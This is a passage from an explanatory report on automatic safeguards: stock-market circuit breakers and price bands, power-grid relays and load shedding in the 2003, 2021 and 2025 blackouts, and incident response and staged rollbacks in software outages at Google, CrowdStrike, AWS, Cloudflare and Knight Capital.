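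The finding about waiting orders is more convincing than the one about trading volume. The staff measured waiting orders in the first minute, before most of the pauses, but measured volume over the whole first hour, when the pauses may have affected it. They did not directly test whether unopened holdings caused the pauses. But the link with the S&P 500 remained after they accounted for volume and waiting orders, so something else about funds that hold US shares must have mattered, and late openings would be consistent with that.

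The market-wide halt depends on the same prices, since a fall in the S&P 500 triggers it and the index is calculated from the prices of its member shares. After August 2015 the company that runs the index began calculating it from prices on all exchanges. The working group thinks this probably made the index more accurate before the halts of 2020.

When market-wide halts stopped share trading in March 2020, share futures kept trading for about a minute. The futures exchange, CME, did not receive the automatic message that announces a halt, so its staff waited for the NYSE to announce it on the conference call and then stopped futures by hand. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that gap, a small number by the standards of the flash crash. Options exchanges stopped automatically but still had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. The delay did little damage on these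 occasions. In a faster fall, a minute in which people can sell futures but not shares could push futures prices down sharply, and shares would then reopen against those lower prices.

### Reopening without information

In 2015 a share or fund could pause, reopen at a poor price and pause again. An amendment to the price-band plan changed how trading reopens after a pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017) explains that a pause now lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the share, and that no other venue may trade it until new bands are in place. The listing exchanges also agreed to extend a pause automatically if the waiting orders would not produce a price within a set range. The SEC approved the change in January 2017, but the data systems were not ready, so the exchanges delayed it until as late as 30 November, more than two years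 after the 2015 episode.

Trading in March 2020 provided some evidence that the new reset works. After a market-wide halt, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX could extend a reopening auction if the price would have fallen outside the range, but Nasdaq could not. Funds on Nasdaq were more likely than funds on the other two exchanges to hit their price bands within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening. The comparison is rough because the exchanges' funds also differ in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the other exchanges' method.

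The halt of 16 March had the opposite problem, because it came before the market had produced much information. The index reached the threshold one second after the opening bell, when the vast majority of its stocks had not finished their opening auctions. Futures prices could have shown investors where the market was heading, but the futures exchange did not allow them to fall more than 5 percent overnight. They had hit that limit before each of the three early halts, so investors could see that sellers would accept a price at least 5 percent lower, but not how much lower.

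In October 2020, at the industry's request, the futures exchange widened its overnight limit to 7 percent, the same threshold as the first halt for shares. It also began letting share-index futures resume trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that investors can see five minutes of futures prices before shares reopen. Some members of an earlier industry task force had doubted whether the market should halt so soon after the open. As further halts occurred, they dropped the idea of a later start, partly because traders had learned how the existing rule worked.

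### Trading through the night

The halts were designed on the assumption that most trading happens between 9:30 and 16:00, but exchanges are extending their hours. The SEC has approved plans by 24X, NYSE Arca and Nasdaq to trade for up to 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (5 August 2026) also approved price bands for trading from 21:00 to 4:00. The bands are due to start on 6 December 2026.

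The overnight bands are simpler than the daytime ones. They are set from two prices, the official close and the last sale at 19:45. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher, with a minimum distance of $3 for shares that closed at $1 or more. If a share closed at $100 and had fallen to $90 by 19:45 after poor results, its bands that night would be $72 and $120. The bands do not move with the market. Venues reject orders beyond a band, but a price that reaches one triggers no pause.

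The exchanges decided against automatic pauses in overnight trading because they expect too few traders for a reopening auction to find a sensible price. The listing exchange may still halt a share if it judges this necessary, but the share then cannot trade until the overnight session ends. Omitting automatic pauses is a reasonable precaution, because the March 2020 reopenings depended on plenty of buyers. But it also returns the decision to people, who may have to notice the problem and act at 3 a.m.

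The exchanges expect the bands to affect trading rarely. They applied 18 percent bands to past data from Blue Ocean, a private venue that already trades overnight, and found that about one share or fund a night would have come close enough to be affected. These accounted for less than 0.1 percent of volume. Blue Ocean rejects orders beyond 20 percent, so the data could not show how many investors had tried to trade further out. An average over ordinary nights is also a poor guide to a night like 8 March 2020, when futures fell to their limit after oil prices collapsed.

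On such a night the linked markets would again have different rules. S&P 500 futures can fall at most 7 percent overnight, while a fund that holds the same 500 shares could fall 20 percent. Sellers who could not trade futures below their limit would have a reason to sell the fund instead. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argued after 2020 that share and futures markets should also coordinate their halts before the open. Optiver is a trading firm and would benefit from longer trading hours, but the gap it describes is real, because the market-wide halts begin only at 9:30.

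Even the price bands will leave gaps, since none apply between 4:00 and 9:30 or between 16:00 and 21:00. The exchanges left out the early morning because companies often publish results then and prices need room to adjust. They plan to replace the overnight bands by late 2027 with ones that move with the market, once they have seen how people trade at night.

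## Automatic protection in power grids

A power grid cannot pause for fifteen minutes with little loss, as a stock exchange can, because shutting down the whole grid causes a blackout that takes hours or days to reverse. Engineers therefore protect grids with automatic devices that disconnect parts of the system within seconds or fractions of a second. This usually confines a fault to the place where it happened, but on 14 August 2003 it helped spread a failure in Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, where about 50 million people lost power.

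### Why a grid cannot wait for people

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so power stations have to generate it as customers use it. The alternating current normally has a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), large deviations make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades.

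How fast frequency falls depends on how much spare generating capacity is running and ready to respond. Texas had little left in the early hours of 15 February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid standards body NERC, reports that a failure at 01:18 lowered frequency by about 2.6 thousandths of a hertz per second for every 100 megawatts (MW) lost. A failure two minutes later lowered it by 4.35 thousandths. At the second rate, if nothing replaced the lost power, the sudden failure of a 1,000 MW nuclear unit would lower frequency from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz in about 16 seconds. Texas starts cutting off customers automatically at 59.3 Hz.

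Operators have little control over which lines carry the power. It divides among all the available paths, and more of it flows where the impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current, is lower. When one line disconnects, its share moves to the others immediately. Suppose three identical lines each carry 600 MW into a city and can each safely carry 850 MW. If one disconnects, the other two carry 900 MW each. If one of those disconnects to protect itself, the last line is left with 1,800 MW, more than twice its limit, and disconnects too. Each disconnection protects a line, but together they black out the city, an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling.

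The main defence is to keep spare capacity on the grid before a fault occurs. Under the N-1 rule, operators must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator, which in the example limits the total to 1,700 MW. After such a loss, the US rules of 2003 gave operators up to 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one. Operators therefore have minutes to restore the safety margin, while automatic equipment deals with the fault itself.

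### Relays, generator protection and load shedding

The first layer of protection is the relay, a device that monitors a line and disconnects it when something is wrong. When a tree touches a line, the short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage drop. The most common type of relay continuously divides the voltage, V, by the current, I, to get the line's apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

If the measured impedance, Z, drops below a set value for a set time, the relay trips the line. It can do this in less than a tenth of a second.

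Each relay has up to three settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers faults on the nearest 80 percent of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a short wait. Zone 3 reaches far past the end of the line and usually waits one or two seconds, so that it acts only if the relays closer to a distant fault have failed to trip. Its weakness is that a heavily overloaded line on a grid with low voltage also has a high I and a low V, and therefore a low Z. The relay cannot distinguish this from a short circuit using a single reading.

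The second layer protects generators, which are usually the most expensive machines on the grid. If frequency or voltage strays too far, relays disconnect the generator before it is damaged, so that it can help to restart the grid later. But disconnecting it reduces the grid's supply, often when supply is already short.

Automatic load shedding is the last resort. Relays cut off blocks of customers in steps as frequency falls, on the theory that a few controlled blackouts are better than a general one. US rules in 2003 required these steps to cover at least 25 to 30 percent of demand. The first step generally came at 59.3 Hz and the last just above 57.5 Hz, the level at which generators' own protection would act. Some areas also had an optional system that cut off customers when local voltage dropped to about 90 percent of normal.

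Protection systems must disconnect customers before generators. Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of demand and 8,500 MW of generation, and each step cuts 1,000 MW of demand. After the first step the region is still 500 MW short, and frequency falls more slowly. The second step leaves a surplus of 500 MW, and frequency recovers. But if a generator producing 1,200 MW trips between the two steps, the region is still 700 MW short after the second. Companies that own different equipment therefore have to agree on their settings.

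### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout began at FirstEnergy, a utility serving the area around Cleveland and Akron. At 14:14 its alarm software stalled. The operators relied on alarms to tell them when a line had failed, and the system had no alarm for its own failure. Over the next 40 minutes, two of the company's servers failed. Its computer staff restarted one at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen and the staff did not check with the control room.

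Between 15:05 and 15:42 three of the area's main high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Neighbouring utilities, the regional coordinator and a nuclear plant all phoned FirstEnergy's operators, and the plant called three times to report wild swings in voltage. The operators assumed the trouble was on another company's system. At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating. Three minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

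Power moved onto smaller lines, which overloaded and failed one after another. At 16:05:55 one of these tripped and pushed more power onto Sammis-Star, the last big line from the south-east. Two seconds later Sammis-Star tripped, and the fast phase began. The line had not touched anything and had no short circuit. Its current was about 120 percent of its rating and the voltage at one end was about 91 percent of normal, which together would lower Z by roughly a quarter from its value at full rated load. That put the reading inside the zone 3 setting, so the relay tripped the line, as it was designed to do.

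Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 settings, or on zone 2 settings that engineers had adjusted to reach as far. The power surging around Lake Erie registered as a series of faults on the relays along its path. At 16:10:38 northern Ohio lost its last main link to the east. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand in the Cleveland and Akron area before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 MW the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that responded to low voltage, and its operators did not try to shed load by hand. It is doubtful that they could have done so in time. Their written procedures allowed it, but the company had planned for generation shortages, when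 it would rotate cuts among districts. It could switch off few districts remotely and would have had to send people out to switch off the rest. The supervisor's warning came 20 minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped, and the amount they needed to cut was growing as lines failed.

The investigators also asked what would have happened if the overreaching relays had not acted. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, and the investigators estimated that each line might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before touching something. One smaller line had carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal load for about 20 minutes. They thought the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut demand. There is reason to doubt that FirstEnergy's staff would have done so, since they had just missed an hour and a half of clues. But the regional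 coordinator, whose own monitoring software had been out of order, got its first full picture of FirstEnergy's lines at 16:04, two minutes before the relay acted. It had no authority to order cuts by itself and would have had to persuade FirstEnergy.

The report is less clear about whether automatic protection could still have helped after Sammis-Star tripped. According to one passage, no intervention, human or automatic, could have helped after that moment. Another passage describes modelling of load shedding triggered by low voltage, which FirstEnergy had not installed. It concludes that such a system might have acted as late as 16:09 and dropped enough demand to reduce or eliminate the overloads that followed.

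### How far load shedding worked in 2003

When the north-east separated from the rest of the grid, it had more demand than generation. Automatic load shedding cut roughly 25,000 MW of demand in the affected states and Ontario, most of it within seconds, but much of the region still blacked out. In the Cleveland area, cutting about 1,750 MW in 11 seconds could not stop the fall in frequency because too many local generators had already gone offline.

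Generators had often disconnected too early. Some had relays that tripped when voltage dropped to 90 percent of normal, although the investigators saw little reason for a setting above 80 percent. Many owners had chosen settings without considering local load shedding, and their generators disconnected while the grid was still cutting off customers to match demand to supply. Power was also swinging so violently that load shedding might have failed even if the cuts had been the right size.

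Most of New England kept its power because it had separated with nearly enough generation for its own customers, and fast load shedding made up the difference. Relays also stopped the blackout from spreading further by tripping long lines between Pennsylvania and New York early in the surge. This cut off the unstable area and left the grid to the south and west largely unaffected. The relays could not distinguish which disconnections would contain the failure, which depended largely on geography and the strength of the surrounding network.

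### Texas, 15 February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). That grid could import at most about 1,220 MW from its neighbours, while the two grid operators to its north and east together imported nearly 13,000 MW during the cold spell. On the night of 14 February, power stations in Texas began to fail, mostly because equipment froze. FERC and NERC reconstructed the next two and a half hours as follows, in local time.

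| Time | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:32 | 59.963 Hz | ERCOT warns that reserves are low |
| 00:15 | 59.958 Hz | Level 1 emergency; ERCOT calls on customers who have contracted to cut their use |
| 01:07 | 59.868 Hz | Level 2 emergency; ERCOT prepares to call on more of them |
| 01:20 | 59.944 Hz | Level 3 emergency; ERCOT orders utilities to cut off 1,000 MW of other customers |
| 01:26 | 60.001 Hz | Frequency recovers |
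| 01:45 | 59.820 Hz | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW of cuts |
| 01:49 | 59.504 Hz | Five generators have failed or stopped producing in five minutes, taking 1,712 MW |
| Shortly after 02:00 | Above 59.95 Hz | Frequency is back in its normal range after 10,500 MW of cuts |

At 01:49 demand exceeded generation by 1,200 MW, less than 2 percent of demand. Around then frequency fell low enough to start a nine-minute timer on the relays of many power stations. It stayed below that level for a little over four minutes. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation, and all of ERCOT's grid might have lost power.

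The operators could cut load by hand because the decline was slow for most of the night. FERC and NERC explain that people usually cut load when frequency drifts down, and relays do it when frequency drops fast. ERCOT had also set a criterion in advance, so nobody had to debate whether the situation was bad enough to act. A level 3 emergency meant reserves below 1,430 MW. Reserves fell below that level at 01:18, and the order went out two minutes later.

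Carrying out the order took longer. Frequency returned to normal six minutes after the first cut and eight minutes after crossing the threshold, which would have been uncomfortably close to the nine minutes on the timer. The size of the cuts was a worse problem. The grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation between 01:35 and 01:49, but ERCOT at first ordered cuts of 1,000 MW and then had to order about 8,500 MW more within 15 minutes. A second order at 01:35, when frequency had begun to fall again, would have given the utilities ten more minutes, though the operators could not know how many generators were about to freeze.

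ERCOT was cutting demand to match supply, but the cuts also reduced supply. Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers whom utilities should spare. When utilities cut power to some of these sites, less gas reached the power stations. The cold was also stopping gas wells, so the investigators could not say how much of the loss came from the cuts. Still, a plan for cutting demand can make a shortage worse if it doesn't protect customers that help supply the power stations.

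The cuts eventually reached 20,000 MW and lasted almost three days. Texas had to reserve at least a quarter of its demand for automatic load shedding, and utilities were also sparing hospitals and police stations. With cuts that large, they had few districts left to rotate among, so they also cut power to some of the districts assigned to the relays. If frequency had plunged again, the relays would have had less load to cut because those customers were already off.

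More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages. Ice had also brought down power lines, so the cuts did not cause all of this. But a district disconnected in a deep freeze is not in a safe state, because harm builds up for as long as the power is off.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began with excessively high voltage while plenty of generation was running. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that an expert panel called it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by high voltage.

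Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded. Operators keep voltage in range by having generators and other devices supply or absorb the difference. Excessive voltage can break down insulation, so solar farms, wind farms and transformers have relays that disconnect them when voltage climbs too high.

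ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the panel's final report on 20 March 2026. The panel found that a combination of factors, not a single cause, drove voltage up fast and set off a cascade. It lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output, and generator disconnections. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds.

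In the Iberian blackout, the first generators tripped at 12:32. Power Peak Digest reports that a transformer in Granada tripped on overvoltage, followed by solar, wind and solar-thermal plants in six provinces, with voltage above 435 kilovolts on a grid that normally runs at 400. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* follows the exact times published in the panel's earlier report of October 2025. A second substation tripped at 12:33:16.8. By 12:33:19, frequency on the peninsula was falling and its generators were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. By 12:33:23, the direct-current links to France had also disconnected, leaving the peninsula isolated.

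The loop probably worked as follows. When a power station trips on high voltage, its lines carry less power and so supply more reactive power. If the station had been absorbing reactive power, it stops doing so. The voltage rises further and the next station trips. Each relay protected its own equipment but raised the voltage for its neighbours, much as the overloaded lines in Ohio had shifted their load onto other lines.

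When frequency fell, automatic load shedding followed its settings in both countries and quickly disconnected customers. According to Modern Power Systems, it could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. Load shedding was designed for a shortage of generation, and there was one by then, but rising voltage had caused it. Disconnecting customers may even have made things worse, because it reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

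Small solar installations added to the cascade. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says that manufacturers' data showed many solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, tripping on overvoltage on the day of the blackout. This can happen even when voltage on the main transmission lines is within its limits, because each inverter measures the voltage at its own location. An operator watching the transmission grid could not have seen the problem building up at the inverters.

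Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that some people blamed Spain's reliance on solar and wind power, while the Spanish government and several experts rejected this. The final report does not settle the dispute. Its list of factors includes disconnections by generators that were often renewable, but its recommendations concern voltage control, monitoring and coordination. ENTSO-E says the necessary technology already exists. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

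### When protection contains a failure and when it spreads one

Load shedding acts on frequency, which is an unusually good signal. In normal conditions frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it shows directly whether there is enough generation. A relay in one town can therefore cut customers at the right moment without communicating with any other relay or control room. Frequency is less reliable in the fastest part of a cascade. During the 2003 surge, for example, frequency in Ontario and Michigan differed from frequency on the rest of the grid. Voltage and impedance are less useful signals because they reflect local conditions and a change in either can have several causes.

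Even with a good signal, engineers need to test protection settings against one another. The 2003 investigators found that the settings for lines, generators and load shedding in the north-east were not coordinated to limit a cascade, and that nobody had intended them to be. Companies also used different limits for the same line. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star for 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of total power flow, while its neighbours used an emergency limit of 1,076. When one of them phoned at 15:56 to say that the line was over its limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it. Testing settings after an event is also hard. The investigators had no useful information about why 40 percent of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade had done so.

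Protection designed for one fault can also trip in response to a different condition. In 2003 a scheme in Canada's Maritime provinces, designed to respond to the loss of a line to New England, disconnected 380 MW of generation in response to the surge, although the line was intact. The zone 3 relays in Ohio similarly tripped on an overload, with far larger consequences. Engineers could reduce such false trips by making relays wait longer or by narrowing what they respond to, but a relay might then leave a real short circuit in place. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on their biggest lines. Adding another automatic layer is not an easy answer either. The investigators simulated schemes designed to detect the coming cascade and split the grid at chosen places, and concluded that they would not have worked that day.

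The remaining protection is an operator with the authority to cut off customers without asking permission. This is difficult to do because the customers will notice losing power, and nobody can prove to them that it prevented a blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also asked for clear definitions of emergency conditions and of who has authority in each. After a blackout in 1965, the north-eastern region had required its operators to be able to shed load by hand within ten minutes. The Ohio operators had procedures for cutting off customers, but they had never practised for an emergency on a simulator, and for most of the afternoon they did not know that an emergency was under way.

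## Incident command and automatic rollback in software operations

Companies that run large online services have failures so often that they follow a set routine for responding to them. Unlike grid operators, they can usually roll back to the last version that worked when new software causes trouble. Google has described its methods in books on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping services running. These methods work well when engineers catch a bad release early. They worked much less well in four large failures at other companies, where the old version was faulty, the fix could not reach the broken machines, or the harm had already spread.

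### One commander and one team that changes the system

Google adapted its command structure from the Incident Command System, which firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires. Under the rules in Google's *Incident Response*, the person who declares an incident normally becomes its commander. The commander tracks the whole situation, assigns work, and fills every role nobody else has taken. An operations lead works on the system, and a communications lead keeps customers, executives and other teams informed.

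Google's *Managing Incidents* explains the need for these roles with an invented outage. An engineer watches three of her firm's five data centres fail in quick succession. She rolls back to the previous release, but that does not help. While vice presidents demand to know when the service will return, a colleague she woke at 3:30 a.m. calls another engineer, who installs a small change without telling her. The servers restart with the change and then crash. Everyone meant well, but nobody knew what the others were doing, so Google allows only the operations team to modify the system during an incident.

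The commander should also leave the technical work to someone else. In Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), a practitioner who has handled incidents at Google argues that the two jobs differ so much that one person struggles to switch between them. An experienced fire commander can often do both, but an engineer reading thousands of lines of logs has little attention left for anything else.

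Google advises teams to declare an incident early, when any one of three criteria is met: the problem needs a second team, customers can see it, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. An hour would be far too long in a machine-speed incident, but the first two criteria can be met within a minute.

### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to ignore their usual instinct to find the cause first. They should start by making the system work as well as it can, for example by sending traffic away from broken machines or switching off part of the service. Google calls such actions, including rolling back a recent release, generic mitigations because they help against many different causes.

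An outage of Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' software on groups of machines called clusters, shows what this could save. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The on-call engineer received an alert at 6:41, and at 9:56 her colleagues traced the failure to a corrupted software image, a packaged copy of a program. They spent the next hour rebuilding software to fetch the image from somewhere else, then found another place that needed the same change and had to start again. Just before noon they deleted the corrupted copy, which turned out to be in Google's own storage, and the errors soon stopped.

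Google concluded that rolling all images back to a known good state would have ended the outage by 10:00. To do this, the responders needed to know only where the fault was, but they had no tool for such a rollback. Even with one, they would have spent more than three hours locating the fault. For the first two of those hours they worked without a formal command structure, each pursuing their own line of inquiry.

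A successful mitigation can also hide an unsolved problem. In May 2017 a developer noticed that a new version of Google's voice assistant was making devices request data far too often, and he stopped the release at 25 percent of users. His team blamed a different bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. When users complained nine days later, the team raised the limit again and continued the release. It reached every device on a Saturday, and users lost half their requests that weekend. Google says mitigation stopped the harm three times, and that the team should have held back the release after the first until it knew the cause. As with trading halts, it matters who may restart the activity and on what evidence.

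Runbooks, step-by-step instructions written in advance, speed up the human part of the response. Google's *Introduction* estimates that engineers who use them repair a service about three times as fast as those who improvise, but gives no supporting data. Runbooks also cover only the failures that their writers foresaw. In October 2017 the clocks on servers at PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, began to drift. The on-call engineer completed every step in the runbooks, but the problem remained. Almost two hours after the first alert he declared a major incident, and a larger team tried one remedy after another for about eight hours. Customers hardly noticed, but an incident whose harm doubled every few minutes would have left no time for such a search.

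### One bad release through the pipeline

Google traces roughly 70 percent of its outages to changes in a running system, so it applies many of its safeguards when a change is released. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers give a new version, the "canary", a small share of the traffic while the old version handles the rest. Software compares the error rates of the two versions. Like a circuit breaker, the software can roll back the canary without human approval if the canary's error rate is much higher.

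Suppose a service handles a million requests a minute and normally fails 0.1 percent of them. Its engineers release a new version with a bug that makes 20 percent of the requests it handles fail. They plan to send it 1 percent of the traffic for half an hour, then 10 percent, then 50 percent, then all of it. They will roll back if the new version's failure rate exceeds the old version's by more than one percentage point over five minutes.

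1. At 10:00 the new version starts to receive 10,000 requests a minute, of which about 2,000 fail.
2. At 10:05 the software compares 20 percent with 0.1 percent, and the rule trips.
3. By 10:07 the old version is handling every request again. About 14,000 requests have failed.
4. The engineers receive an alert and look for the bug while the service runs normally.

Releasing the version to everyone would have caused 200,000 requests a minute to fail. At that rate, 1.4 million requests would have failed during the same seven-minute response, and 8 million during a 40-minute response by people.

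The comparison has to be between versions because the failure rate across the whole service would rise only from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

The method is weaker against small faults. If the next release has a bug that affects one request in 2,000, the first stage produces five extra failures a minute on top of the usual ten. That is far too few to trip the rule, so the release passes every stage. Once fully released, the bug causes 500 extra failures a minute, or 720,000 a day, about 50 times as many as the obvious bug caused before the rollback. The engineers could tighten the rule, but then it would trip more often on harmless releases, and Google warns that operators may ignore or disable a check that does this. They could also run each stage for longer, but this would slow releases. Some faults appear only under heavy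 load, so a trial during a quiet hour would miss them however long it lasted.

Google uses a second limit for harm that accumulates slowly. A service with a target of 99.99 percent availability has an "error budget" of 0.01 percent. Once failures from releases and other causes have used it up, the team can stop releasing new versions for the rest of the quarter.

Rollback cannot help when no change caused the failure. In 2015 lightning struck the grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes, and some disks lost power because their backup batteries could not cope with strikes so close together. Staff had to move customers' work off machines before restarting them. They had no procedure for this and had to write new tools. A commander took charge early and assigned the move to a dedicated coordinator. Google considers this one of its better-managed incidents.

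### Updates that skipped the stages

In four large failures at other companies, engineers stopped the original fault within about three hours of the start of the harm, according to the companies' own reports and, for Knight Capital, a regulator's order.

| Failure | Original fault stopped | Normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
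| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 45 minutes | Never; the loss was permanent |

The security company CrowdStrike runs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a file of new patterns for the sensor to look for. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), an error in the file made the sensor read memory outside its proper area, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the file at 05:27. The technology news site The Stack reported that the file had crashed some 8.5 million machines by then.

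CrowdStrike already used staged releases for the sensor's code. New versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated the pattern file as data and sent it out without stages after an automatic check that also had a bug. Four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines and the same proportion had crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down. It has since promised to release such files in stages.

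Withdrawing the faulty file protected machines that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Some restarted and stayed online long enough to download the corrected file. Others kept crashing, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround to apply by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of its level the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

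Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made a similar exception. Its system for detecting bots (automated visitors) depends on a file of traits that it regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows. The file normally lists about 60 traits. The bad version exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the programs that route Cloudflare's traffic crashed.

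Both companies sent these files out quickly because attackers change their methods, and every hour a new detection rule spends in testing leaves customers exposed. That concern is valid, but it does not justify releasing the files without any stages. A file that crashes machines as soon as they load it would crash a small sample within minutes, so CrowdStrike could have caught this error with only a short delay.

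A partly staged change can also confuse the people responding to it. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it was gradually applying the new permissions to its database machines. Every five minutes a query generated the file, which was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack. The company's public status page, which does not depend on its network, happened to go down at the same time, making an attack seem more likely.

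Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28 UTC, though the text of its report puts the start eight minutes earlier. An automatic test detected the failure at 11:31. Engineers were not confident that the bot file was responsible until 13:37, and they needed another 53 minutes to stop the production of new files, test an old one and send it out. Diagnosis took more than two thirds of the three hours. Following Google's rule of undoing recent changes first might have saved much of that time, but somebody would have had to suspect a routine database change made 23 minutes before the errors began.

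### When responders' tools fail with the system

During the Cloudflare outage, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had also failed. After engineers restored the file, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard again for almost an hour. Cloudflare's debugging software also slowed the network because it used so much computing power to record the errors.

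AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a more serious version of this problem. The failure began in the system that keeps the address records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025 two of the copies interfered with each other, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes:

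1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first copy, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

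The deletion also left the records in a state that no copy could update, so people had to repair them. They found the source after 50 minutes. They then had to repair some of their own internal tools, which they did by 01:15, and restored the addresses at 02:25. For part of the night, many customers could not sign in to the AWS console or open a support case.

The database was working again in less than three hours, but the rest of AWS took almost twelve more. The service that starts new virtual servers had lost track of the physical machines it manages. It tried to register them all again at once, the attempts expired before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they restricted new work and restarted some of the service's machines.

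New servers then came online before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it, leaving some customers with too little capacity. At 09:36 engineers turned off automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. Generators that disconnected too early in the 2003 blackout did similar damage. AWS has switched off its address automation worldwide until it can fix the flaw, and is adding a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove.

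The team that runs Google Docs keeps its incident notes on a different Google product, so the notes remain available if Docs fails. Google separately recommends a "big red button", an emergency control prepared in advance, for every service that others depend on. The button must keep working when the service it controls has failed.

### A rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares in 2012. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July its staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code was meant to replace a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag, or marker on an order, that had once switched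 the old function on. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function had originally used a count of completed trades to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

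Knight's staff had installed the code in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days. But the orders that used it did not arrive until 1 August, so the staged installation could not reveal the mistake. That morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to an automatic stop.

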